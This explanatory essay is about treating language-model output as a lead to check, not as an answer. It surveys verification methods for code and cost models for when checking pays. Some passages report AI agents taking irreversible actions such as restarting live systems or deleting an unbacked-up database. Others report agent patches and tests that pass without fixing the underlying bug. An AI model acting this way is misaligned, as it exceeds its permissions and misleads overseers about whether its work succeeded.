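# Using unreliable AI output as a lead to verify

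## What does it mean to use an AI answer as a lead?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. People use these models to answer questions, write software, summarise documents and look for mistakes in other people's work. The output is often right, but when it is wrong, it usually reads just as well. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using models for economic theory, says that machine-written mathematics fails mainly by being fluent, plausible and false, and less by being incoherent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that plausible wording is only weakly linked to truth, and concludes that a reliable research system should separate generating hypotheses from accepting them.

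A person can keep the same separation without building a system. If she takes a model's output as an *answer*, she believes it and acts on it. She can instead take it as a *lead*, using it to choose where to look or what to test, and decide whether to believe it or act on it only after she has checked. Newspaper reporters treat anonymous tips as leads.

### A timeout in an unfamiliar codebase

Suppose a developer is in her first week on a project with several hundred source files. The program sends requests to an outside payment service and gives up too early when that service is slow. She wants to lengthen the request timeout, the number of seconds the program waits for a reply, so she asks a model which line sets it. The model answers `payments/client.py`, line 48, and she opens the file.

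Perhaps line 48 reads `REQUEST_TIMEOUT = 10`, and the function just below it, which contacts the payment service, uses that constant. The output was right, and a search that might have taken half an hour took a minute. Someone who took the output as an answer and copied the file and line into a ticket for a colleague would also have been right, and slightly faster, because checking a correct output only adds time.

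The project may also have no such file, or line 48 may be a comment about currency codes. The developer sees at once that the output is wrong. She has lost thirty seconds and runs an ordinary text search instead. The person who copied the output into a ticket has sent a colleague to look in the wrong place. Someone will find that mistake too, but later, and the colleague will have lost time on it.

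Reading the line may not be enough to verify the lead. Suppose line 48 reads `TIMEOUT = 10`, the file is plainly about payments, and ten seconds matches the delay in the logs, but this constant sets how long the program waits to *open a connection*. The wait for a reply is set in a different file. If the developer reads the line and changes 10 to 30, she is no better off than someone who never opened the file, and probably more confident. To catch the mistake, she can follow the constant to the place where the program uses it. Or she can set it to one second and time how long the program takes to give up on a deliberately slow test server. It still takes ten seconds, which shows that the constant doesn't control the delay she is trying to fix.

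Opening the file and finding a timeout on line 48 doesn't confirm that it is the timeout the developer was looking for. Judging whether the answer seems plausible is a poor way to check, because wrong output tends to be plausible. *Theorist Toolbox* cites an example from mathematics in which language models acting as judges gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false derivations.

### What the belief rests on

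After a good check, the developer can explain how she knows where the timeout is without mentioning the model. She can point to the line, the function that uses it and the result of the slow-server test. If she learned the next day that the model had no access to the project and that the file name was a guess based on common naming habits, her evidence would still hold, while someone who had taken the output as an answer would have lost his only reason to believe it.

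The choice of where to look still depends on the model. If the program sets different timeouts for payments and refunds and the output mentioned only one, the developer won't learn about the other by carefully inspecting that line. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a study of methods for verifying model reasoning, describes similar failures. In one, a verifier that had passed all 42 of its own test cases failed in use because the model it was checking had split the problem into the wrong subproblems, and the verifier checked those. The paper attributes every failure in its catalogue to what the verdict was based on, and none to bad judging. The developer therefore has to investigate her own question, which may differ from the one the model's output addresses.

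### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long separated where an idea comes from and what supports it. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, called the way a thinker finds a theorem the *context of discovery* and the way he presents it to a public the *context of justification*. He held that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, is concerned only with the second. Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". In his account, a scientist tentatively puts forward an idea that is "not yet justified in any way", deduces predictions from it and compares them with experiment. A failed prediction refutes the idea, while a successful one supports it only for the time being, since a later test may still refute it.

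The slow-server test has this form. If line 48 sets the timeout, a program with a 1 on that line stops waiting after one second.

Reichenbach called such testing "control", a word that Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, connects with the German *kontrollieren*, to check equipment or a procedure. In Reichenbach's example, an engineer lets gas into a vacuum tube and sees the current jump. He does not believe it at first, so he checks the wires, batteries and screws. He then swaps in a tube whose behaviour he already knows, to see whether the apparatus gives its usual readings. Developers can easily forget this last step when the apparatus is test code. Before the developer trusts her slow server, she should run the unaltered program against it and check that she still gets the familiar ten seconds.

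Not everyone accepts such a clean division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton held that a sound method of reaching a proposition also helps to prove it. Philosophers did not widely come to see an idea's merit as independent of its origin until the nineteenth century. *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, by Arabatzis, argues that the contexts of discovery and justification cannot be separated. This objection is partly right for AI leads. A decisive check makes the source irrelevant, but few checks are decisive. When a claim passes a weak check, how far to believe it still depends partly on the source's record. The arithmetic at the end of this section shows how much.

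### Being told, and being told where to look

Taking an output as an answer resembles believing what another person says, which philosophers discuss under the name of *testimony*. Hume held that people are right to believe reports only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Reid replied that children believe what they hear long before they have made any such observations, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. The dispute continues between reductionists, who require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and non-reductionists, who grant a presumptive right to believe that lapses when there is reason for doubt. The two views differ less than usual about AI output, because anyone who knows that models produce confident falsehoods already has some reason for doubt, and so even non-reductionism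 gives her little support for believing what a model tells her.

Other philosophers think that a speaker offers something besides evidence. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that a person who tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it. Hinchman (2005) takes a similar view in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* and gives an example that fits leads almost exactly. Someone remarks that the Liar Paradox, the puzzle about a sentence that asserts its own falsehood, comes from a letter of St Paul. A companion answers that it is much older, adds "don't take my word for it", and names two entries to look up in Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers. On Hinchman's analysis, the companion still asserts the claim but has withdrawn the invitation to trust, so the hearer is left with the two entries to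 check.

A model's output leaves its reader in much the same position, whatever its tone. Nobody will explain "line 48" or take the blame if it's wrong, as a colleague would.

Using an AI answer as a lead means checking it before believing it. The user need not know how accurate the model is in general, provided she can check this particular answer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig, between an informant, whose sincerity and competence a hearer assesses, and a mere source such as a thermometer, which people only test for accuracy. Once people have tested a thermometer, they believe it without confirming each reading, whereas a lead can come from a less reliable source but takes more work to use.

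Philosophical doubts about trusting AI matter less for leads than for answers. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information and that trusting it is therefore not a route to knowledge. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines the strategies people use to assess familiar sources and finds that chatbots present a new difficulty. Both papers are about believing the output, whereas a developer who checks the output against the code ends up believing the code.

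Pritchard's conclusion may also be too strong. *Testimonial reliabilism*, one of the positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, holds that a hearer's justification depends on the reliability of the processes that produce the belief. A reliabilist could say that a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 on some narrow type of question justifies belief in its answers to such questions without any check. The same article reports C. A. J. Coady's point that most people lack the time and resources to confirm what they hear about history or medicine. Snyder (2026), in *Triangulating for Truthiness*, is stricter and advises software teams to treat model outputs as "always hypotheses until proven otherwise". The case for treating AI answers as leads requires only that errors be hard to spot from the wording alone and that checking be less trouble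 than the mistakes it prevents.

### Which outputs can be leads

A claim is easy to check when it comes with directions to its evidence, because the reader can skip most of the search. The directions might be a file and line number (`payments/client.py`, line 48), a legal citation, or a *reproducer*, a small program that makes a reported bug happen when someone runs it.

Other claims come with no directions for checking them. "The program retries failed payments three times" can still be a lead, since the developer can wait to believe it, but she must work out what would show it to be true. She might make a payment fail on purpose and count the attempts. She might also ask the model for the relevant file and line, though that answer is more AI output and may be wrong too. For some claims, such as "this design will be easy to maintain", she may have no practical check and should leave them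 open. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes software that follows this rule. Models in the system propose claims and checks, but conventional program code computes every verdict. A check that cannot run does not count in a claim's favour, and the system reports it as "not verified".

Checking comes too late to prevent the effects of an action the AI has already taken. A *coding agent*, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project, might change line 48 itself, restart the live payment system and then report what it did. The developer can check the report, but by the time she reads it, customers are paying under the new setting. She can inspect the change and perhaps undo it, but if the agent deleted a database that had no backup, she can only find out what she has lost. Installing a package of shared code can also be an action of this sort, because the package may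 run its own code during installation. Attackers who register package names that models invent depend on that.

An AI agent's work can be treated as a lead until its effects become hard to undo. If the agent edits a separate copy of the code that nobody has put into use, the edit is only a proposal. It amounts to a claim, such as "this change lengthens the timeout", with the altered lines attached. A developer who wants leads from an agent has to make sure it stops before its changes go into use.

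### The terms, with small numbers

*Ground truth* is the thing a claim is about, or a record of it, checked independently of the model. Asking the same model whether it is sure does not count. For the timeout, ground truth is the source code and the behaviour of the running program.

A *hallucination* is a plausible output that refers to something nonexistent or states something false. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) uses the word more narrowly for code, to mean only references to things that do not exist, not ordinary bugs. The timeout case supports Willison's title, because the missing file was easy to notice, while the mistake about what a real line did almost went unnoticed.

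Suppose a model examines a program and reports 100 bugs, of which 80 are real. Its *precision*, the share of reported findings that are right, is 80%. The other 20 reports are *false positives*. A developer checks all 100 reports and catches 15 of the 20 false positives, so the *detection rate* of her check, the share of wrong outputs it catches, is 75%. She accepts the other five. Accepting wrong AI output is called *overreliance*, and checking has reduced it here but not eliminated it. If she never rejects a real bug, she accepts 85 reports, of which 80, or 94%, are right.

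Now keep the check and change the source. Another model also reports 100 bugs, but only 20 are real. The same 75% detection rate removes 60 of the 80 false positives and lets 20 through, beside the 20 real ones. Half of what passed is wrong. In general, if *p* is the precision before checking and *d* the detection rate, and the check rejects nothing that is right, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

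p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

When *d* is 1, the result is 1 for any source that is ever right, so the answer's origin doesn't matter. Below 1, the model's record matters, and it matters more as the check gets weaker. The model's stated confidence might help to decide which outputs to check most closely, but only if it tracks actual accuracy. An exact match between the two is called *calibration*.

Whether 94% is good enough depends on how much harm the other 6% can do. Five wrong settings in a payment system could do much more harm than five false bug reports, which waste an afternoon. The formula is only part of the answer to when checking makes a partly reliable model safe to use, because it leaves out the effort of checking and the harm done by errors the check misses.

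## What does each kind of check establish?

That formula uses a single detection rate, but a real check catches some kinds of error well and others not at all. Compiling a program, for example, exposes every misspelled function name but no wrong timeouts. Common checks on code range from opening a cited line, the weakest, to a machine-checked proof, the strongest. This order is only rough, because a proof that a program never crashes can miss a wrong invoice total that one short test would catch.

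### Opening the line and looking up the name

Opening a cited line shows whether it exists and what it contains, which catches invented files and misquoted code. It would not have caught the connection timeout error, because line 48 was real but controlled a different wait.

Looking up a name in the project or in a library's documentation catches functions and settings that the model made up. It doesn't catch a real name used with the wrong meaning. In Python, `sorted(prices)` returns a sorted copy of a list, while `prices.sort()` sorts the list itself and returns `None`. If a model writes `prices = prices.sort()`, a lookup will confirm that `sort` exists, but the line sets `prices` to `None` instead of the sorted list. Finding a name in a package registry, a public store of shared code, establishes even less, because an attacker may have registered a name that models invent.

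### One call, or no other calls

Suppose the developer wants to delete an old function, `legacy_refund`. A model reports that `refunds.py` calls it on line 210. She opens the file and sees the call, so she knows that the file still calls the function.

If the model's output is that nothing else calls the function, she has no specific line to check. She would need a complete search to confirm the claim, though a single call would refute it. Popper saw the same asymmetry in scientific theories. A text search of the whole project is quick and finds most calls, but it misses a line such as `getattr(module, "legacy_" + action)`, which puts the function's name together while the program runs. It also misses calls from outside the project, such as those in a nightly job in another repository or, if the project is a published library, in its users' programs. She may be able to establish only that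 no file in this repository contains the name, and then have to decide whether that is enough to delete the function.

The stronger checks differ in the same way. One run of a program can show that it has a bug, but to show that it has none, she would need to know what it does on every input.

### Compiling and running the program

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the machine, and stops if the code refers to something undefined. A type checker looks for mismatched kinds of value, such as text where the program needs a number. Both check rarely run lines as carefully as the rest. Neither checks what the numbers mean. If a library counts its timeout in milliseconds and the model writes `timeout = 30` as if the unit were seconds, the program compiles but times out after 0.03 seconds. Running it once against the payment service would expose the error.

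Willison argued in 2025 that invented methods and libraries are the least harmful hallucinations a language model can produce, because the program stops with an error as soon as someone runs it. He was responding to developers who had lost confidence in the models after seeing such inventions. The developer can fix the error or paste it back into the model, and coding agents that run their own code often correct it unprompted. A false statement in an essay triggers no such error, so a reader needs knowledge and suspicion to find it. Willison thinks the real risk in code is a mistake that the compiler or interpreter does not catch at once, where tidy names and convincing comments discourage a closer look. He advises developers never to trust code until they have seen it work or, better, seen it fail and then fixed it.

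The ranking seems right to me*.

This check works only if the program reaches the invented name, though, because Python looks up a method only when it executes the line that uses it. An invented method in the code for declined cards can go unnoticed for weeks, until a customer's card is declined. Willison's regrets are mostly about rarely used branches like this. Invented package names are another exception, because installing the package can do the damage before the program starts.

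His larger point, that the danger lies in code that runs and does the wrong thing, fits a case in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* by the security company Trail of Bits. A developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for finding code copied between projects, and it crashed. Claude, Anthropic's model, attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself. The diagnosis was plausible because deep recursion can crash a Python program. Claude filed a detailed bug report and a rewrite of the function without recursion.

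Vendetect's creator reviewed the rewrite and found that the crash was gone, but the tool's output was now empty and its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, were failing. He reproduced the crash in the original code and found the cause within minutes. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. macOS treats such names as the same by default, so Git, which tracks versions of the code, reported an error, and Vendetect printed it along with a trace of its own code. The function that Claude rewrote had never called itself more than a few times.

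Running the new version showed that the crash had stopped, but not that the recursive function had caused it or that Vendetect still found copied code. Someone could have tested the diagnosis by measuring how deep the recursion went when the program crashed, and the repair by running Vendetect on two projects already known to share code.

### Automated tests

An automated test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. It catches wrong results on the inputs somebody thought to include, and keeps catching them as the code changes. If a shop discounts orders over 100 euros and the tests only try orders of 50 and 200, they will miss a bug that also discounts orders of exactly 100.

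Some tests cannot fail. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited test code that earlier researchers had released for a collection of short programming problems. The code defined its assertions, the lines that compare actual with expected results, but never called them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a subtler version of this problem in changes that coding agents had made to speed up software. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with accepted changes also passed on the old, slow code. Only 18 of 30 accepted changes met the study's criterion for a real improvement. Running a new test on the old code first takes little effort and shows whether the test can detect the problem, which is why Willison prefers to see code fail before seeing it work.

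Even working tests accept a lot of wrong code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, and found 484 wrong patches, or proposed code changes, that passed their task's tests. The researchers added 493 tests across 143 tasks, and these rejected 264 of the 484 patches, or 55%. They added no tests to another 81 tasks, mostly because the reference solution was the only correct patch they had, so they could not confirm that a new test would accept a correct solution written differently.

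*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found similar failures by comparing code from older models with 212 changes that people had made to open-source projects. The compiler rejected some of the model code because it used undeclared names. Other code passed the projects' tests without fixing the bug or adding the feature. Sometimes the model had changed nothing, so the code still passed every test it had passed before.

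Tests also leave out much of what maintainers, the people responsible for a project, care about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The patches had already passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of them, after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had actually merged.

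Maintainers rejected half the patches, but not all of those were wrong. Some failed to solve the issue or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was from 2025. METR's result is therefore better evidence of what tests fail to check than of how good current agents are.

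### Reproducers

A reproducer can settle whether a failure happens. If a model reports that a certain file crashes an image viewer, the developer can open the file and see whether the viewer crashes. This filters out vague or imaginary bug reports.

The failure may still not be a bug in the suspected program. A reproducer that closes a file and then tries to read from it may crash a library, but if the library's documentation forbids that order of calls, the fault lies in the reproducer. The explanation that comes with a real failure may also be wrong. When Anthropic had Claude look for bugs in popular Python packages, Claude found a real one in `numpy.random.wald`, which draws random numbers, but proposed an incorrect fix. The people who repaired the function traced the error to a numerically unstable calculation, in which small rounding errors grow.

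Developers often reuse a reproducer to test the repair, but it is a much weaker check for that purpose. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes patches to the kernel, the core of an operating system, that stopped the reproducer from crashing without removing the cause of the crash. Some returned early, before the program reached the operation that failed. Others replaced a bad value with a valid one so that the program could continue. A patch that repairs one fault can also let the program run on into another, so a crash after the patch is only weak evidence that the repair failed.

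### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can establish that a program has a particular property for every input. Someone states the property in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, a person or a model writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows. The checker rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, which makes this method well suited to unreliable models.

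Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain what the proofs state. Many libraries come with a *fuzz harness*, a small program that feeds random data to the library to find crashes. The project compiled each harness and its library into one program. Software then generated the statement to prove: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proof, typically about 600,000 lines, and the Rocq checker verified it. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the new version. The work covered 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only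 on inputs of tens of megabytes, so random testing would be unlikely to find them.

The proofs depend on the harness, formal models of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker, any of which can contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system, that revealed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor.

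The harness is the more serious limit, because it fixes how the program uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads only once, and the resulting proof is correct. But the reading function limits each request to the stream's *total* length instead of the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. Programs commonly read a stream in pieces, and the proof does not cover that use.

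Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proving statements about every legal sequence is harder, since the sequences can be arbitrarily long. Someone also has to decide which sequences are legal, and the proof checker can't help with that.

A formal statement can even be true for a reason that makes it useless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, give an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so the translated statement is true and a checker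 would accept a proof of it.

The same thing can happen when a model writes the formal description of what a program should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with faulty code, and sorted the specifications that wrongly passed into "misled" ones, which copied the code's mistake, and "weak" ones, which were too loose to expose the bug.

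A person who relies on a proof still has to read the statement it proves and check that it says what she meant, which can be far less work than reading the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, or 0.4% as many. Sometimes an independent statement already exists to compare against, though few payment systems have one. When Anthropic had models write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the theorem they had proved matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

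### A second model as the checker

Asking another model to review an output takes little effort and works well on small problems. Farrag gave six current models short Python and Java programs with their written requirements. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. They also rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain the problem and propose a fix. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, a review that includes explanations and fixes flags nearly all 10 and about five correct ones, so about a third of the flagged programs are correct.

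These results are much better than earlier ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models judging code without running it rejected a lot of correct code, especially when asked for explanations and fixes. Newer models and better labels each account for some of the difference. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that an audit had labeled correct, so a reviewer that rejected one of them was right.

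In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model judged formal specifications it had written and accepted 49 of the 191 (about a quarter) that test cases showed to be wrong. This result is less reassuring than Farrag's, but the task was harder and the model was judging its own work, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

A second model adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose checks A and B each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. Now suppose 10 out of every 100 errors are invisible to both checks. Each check misses 20 in total, so it also misses 10 of the other 90, or one in nine. If these remaining misses are independent, B misses about 1.1 of the 10 visible errors that A missed. Adding the 10 invisible errors, both checks miss about 11%.

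Of 100 errors, A misses 20, and B catches 9 of those, where an independent check would have caught 16. Adding a third check with the same blind spot only reduces the misses to 10.1%, and no number of such checks will reduce them below 10%. Running the program may do much better, since if it catches 80% of the errors that both A and B missed, about 2% of all errors remain.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

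*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both shares at 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The invisible tenth corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written verdicts. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 20% would jointly miss 8%, twice the 4% expected if they were independent.

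Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a checker from another company. When they read the models' judgments from internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. A less similar checker may also be less accurate, and in their data accuracy mattered more than dissimilarity.

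Other studies have also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so progress in accuracy may not solve the problem. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

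Trail of Bits found that three leading models gave the same Python translation of a C function that adds one to a number. C does not define what happens when the number is already the largest its type can hold, whereas Python produces a larger one. None of the models mentioned this difference, and comparing their answers would not have revealed it.

### Tests from the model that wrote the code

When a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests can repeat the program's mistake. Suppose a shop gives a discount on purchases over 100 euros. If the model misreads this as "100 or more" when writing the program, it may well also write a test that expects a discount at exactly 100. The test will then pass because it matches the program, even though both get the shop's rule wrong.

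Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with five models. They collected faulty programs the models had written, left out those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the hardest one to detect for each task. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

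Independence helped, but three-quarters of these hard faults still went undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests written by the same AI as the code are no longer independent evidence, and that the user must still check whether the tests capture what she wanted. In the discount example, she can do this by writing down what an order of exactly 100 euros should cost before she looks at the model's code or tests.

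## When is a lead worth the cost of checking?

Working out what an order of exactly 100 euros should cost takes a minute, but other checks take an afternoon. A developer who spends an afternoon confirming something she could have found herself in an hour would have been better off not asking the AI. A simple model of these tradeoffs shows when she should ask, when she should check the answer, and when she can skip the check.

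### Asking, when the check is perfect

Asking the model takes *a* minutes, checking its output takes *c* minutes, and doing the task without the model takes *s* minutes. The output is right with probability *p*. We assume for now that the check catches every error and never rejects a right output, that the developer makes no mistakes when she does the task herself, and that a wrong lead neither helps nor hinders her.

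If she asks and checks, she always spends *a* + *c*. When the output is wrong, she then has to do the task anyway, so on average she spends

a + c + (1 − p)s.

This is less than *s* when

p > (a + c)/s.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, asking a model takes 2 minutes and checking its answer takes 10. Asking saves time on average if the model is right more than 12/60, or 20%, of the time. If it is right 25% of the time, the user spends 12 minutes on every task plus a full hour on the three in four where the answer is wrong. That averages 57 minutes, only 3 less than doing it by hand. If the model is right 80% of the time, the average is 24 minutes.

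How long the check takes matters as much as how accurate the model is. If checking took 30 minutes, the model would have to be right more than 53% of the time, and if it took 58 minutes, no model would be good enough. Even a model that is never wrong can make her at most *s*/(*a* + *c*) times as fast, which here is five times. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on what it means for AI to save time, compares this maximum to Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a whole program can run when only part of it speeds up.

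### Checks that miss errors

Now suppose the check catches only a share *d* of wrong outputs but still rejects no right ones. An output that passes is right with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)). For a model that is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), this probability is 93% when *d* is 0.7 and 99.75% when *d* is 0.99.

To decide whether 93% is good enough, the developer needs one more number, the loss *L* from acting on an error. An error that she catches costs her *s*, because she does the task by hand, and one that she misses costs *L*. The average cost of asking and checking becomes

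a + c + (1 − p)(ds + (1 − d)L).

With a model that is right 80% of the time and a check that catches 70% of its mistakes, the task takes her 50 minutes on average if a missed mistake takes 500 minutes to fix. That is slightly better than working by hand. If a missed mistake takes 5,000 minutes to fix, the average rises to 320 minutes, and she should not have asked the model. A check that catches 99% of mistakes would lower that average to 34 minutes. Keeping the 70% check but using a model that is right 95% of the time would help much less, lowering it only to 89 minutes.

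### Accepting without a check

The developer can also act on the output without checking it, which costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Checking is cheaper than that when

d(1 − p)(L − s) > c.

The check exposes an error with probability *d*(1 − *p*), and each time it does, she loses *s* minutes instead of *L*. Suppose a missed error loses her 500 minutes and the check is perfect. If the model is right 95% of the time, checking saves an average of 22 minutes, so a 10-minute check is worthwhile. If the model is right 99% of the time, the average saving falls to 4.4 minutes, less than the check takes. The 10-minute check stops being worthwhile when the model is right about 97.7% of the time.

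Average minutes per task, with a perfect check and a loss of 500 minutes per mistake:

| Chance the output is right | By hand | Ask and check | Ask and accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 57 | 377 |
| 80% | 60 | 24 | 102 |
| 95% | 60 | 15 | 27 |
| 99% | 60 | 12.6 | 7 |

High stakes can also make checking pointless when the check is imperfect. With the same 80% model and 70% check, an output that passes is still wrong 7% of the time. If acting on a wrong output loses 5,000 minutes, acting on one that passes loses 349 minutes on average, far more than the hour it takes to do the work by hand. The developer should do the work herself whether or not the output passes, so she may as well skip the check.

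*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that act on stored information. The agent can act, abstain and take a fixed loss, or first spend resources on a check that is sometimes wrong. The check is useful only when the stakes are in a middle range. The agent would act even after a bad result if the stakes were lower, and abstain even after a good result if they were higher. For the developer with the 80% model and the 70% check, checking loses the least time on average when a mistake would waste between about 131 and 660 minutes. With a 99% check, the upper limit rises to about 18,000 minutes, or 300 hours. So a stronger check mainly helps by letting her use the model on tasks where mistakes would waste a lot of time.

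### Better models, less checking

The developer checks every output from the model that is right 95% of the time and acts on no errors, but she checks nothing from the model that is right 99% of the time and acts on one error in every hundred outputs. Her work with the better model is faster but slightly less reliable. If *L* counts all the harm, this trade is sensible, because a 1% chance of losing 500 minutes is an expected loss of 5 minutes, and a check takes 10.

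Checking is rarely all or nothing, and Lijo analyses a worker who chooses how long to look. If an error is present, the chance that she has not yet found it decays exponentially with time. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses her 600. She should then check only if more than 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Above that rate, she checks just long enough that 0.85% of outputs still get through with an error. A model that errs 2% of the time therefore needs less checking than one that errs 30% of the time, but the same share of errors gets through. With search patterns that aren't exponential, that share varies with the model's error rate.

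Underestimating the model's error rate loses more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who underestimates the rate tenfold appears to save 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once missed errors are counted, compared with 7 minutes for someone who overestimates it tenfold.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion about a worker who divides limited time among many projects. A larger model always raises her total output if she judges the AI's ability correctly, but it can lower her output over some range of model sizes if she overrates the AI, because she reduces her effort faster than the model improves.

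### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose a mistake takes up 500 minutes in all, 100 of the developer's time and 400 of her customers'. Counting only her own time, she checks if (1 − *p*)(100 − 60) is more than 10, so she stops checking once the model is right more than 75% of the time. With a model that is right 70% of the time, she checks, and the average total is 30 minutes. With one that is right 80% of the time, she accepts the output unchecked, which saves her 2 minutes but raises the average total to 102, more than if she had never asked the model.

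In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general version. In their model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the output. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and she redoes the task whenever she catches one. She maximises her own benefit, while her institution cares more than she does about success and failure. Depending on her abilities, she does best to work by hand, to delegate without checking, or to delegate and check.

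The worker in the model delegates either everything or nothing, because her benefit changes linearly with the share of work she delegates. A slightly better AI can therefore make a worker who is poor at checking switch abruptly from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it, which can leave the institution with worse results than it had without AI. A small improvement in her checking can have the same effect if it leads her to delegate before she checks well enough. This can happen even when everyone in the model judges the AI accurately, though overrating it makes the losses larger.

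Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got 44.7% fully right. With an AI that got 36.8% right, the clinician got 39.5% fully right and took about a third less time. Using the model, the researchers infer from these figures that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician's results can't test the theory, but they show how little checking a worker may do in exchange for speed.

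Effort alone can make deferring to AI rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, assume a person who knows her own chance of being right, *P*<sub>H</sub>, and the AI's, *P*<sub>AI</sub>. She can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself with effort λ. A right answer earns her γ and a wrong one costs her β. She accepts when

P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β).

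If γ + β = 100 and the effort cost λ is 10, she accepts answers from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than she is. In theory, a bonus of λ/*P*<sub>H</sub> for solving the problem correctly herself cancels this bias.

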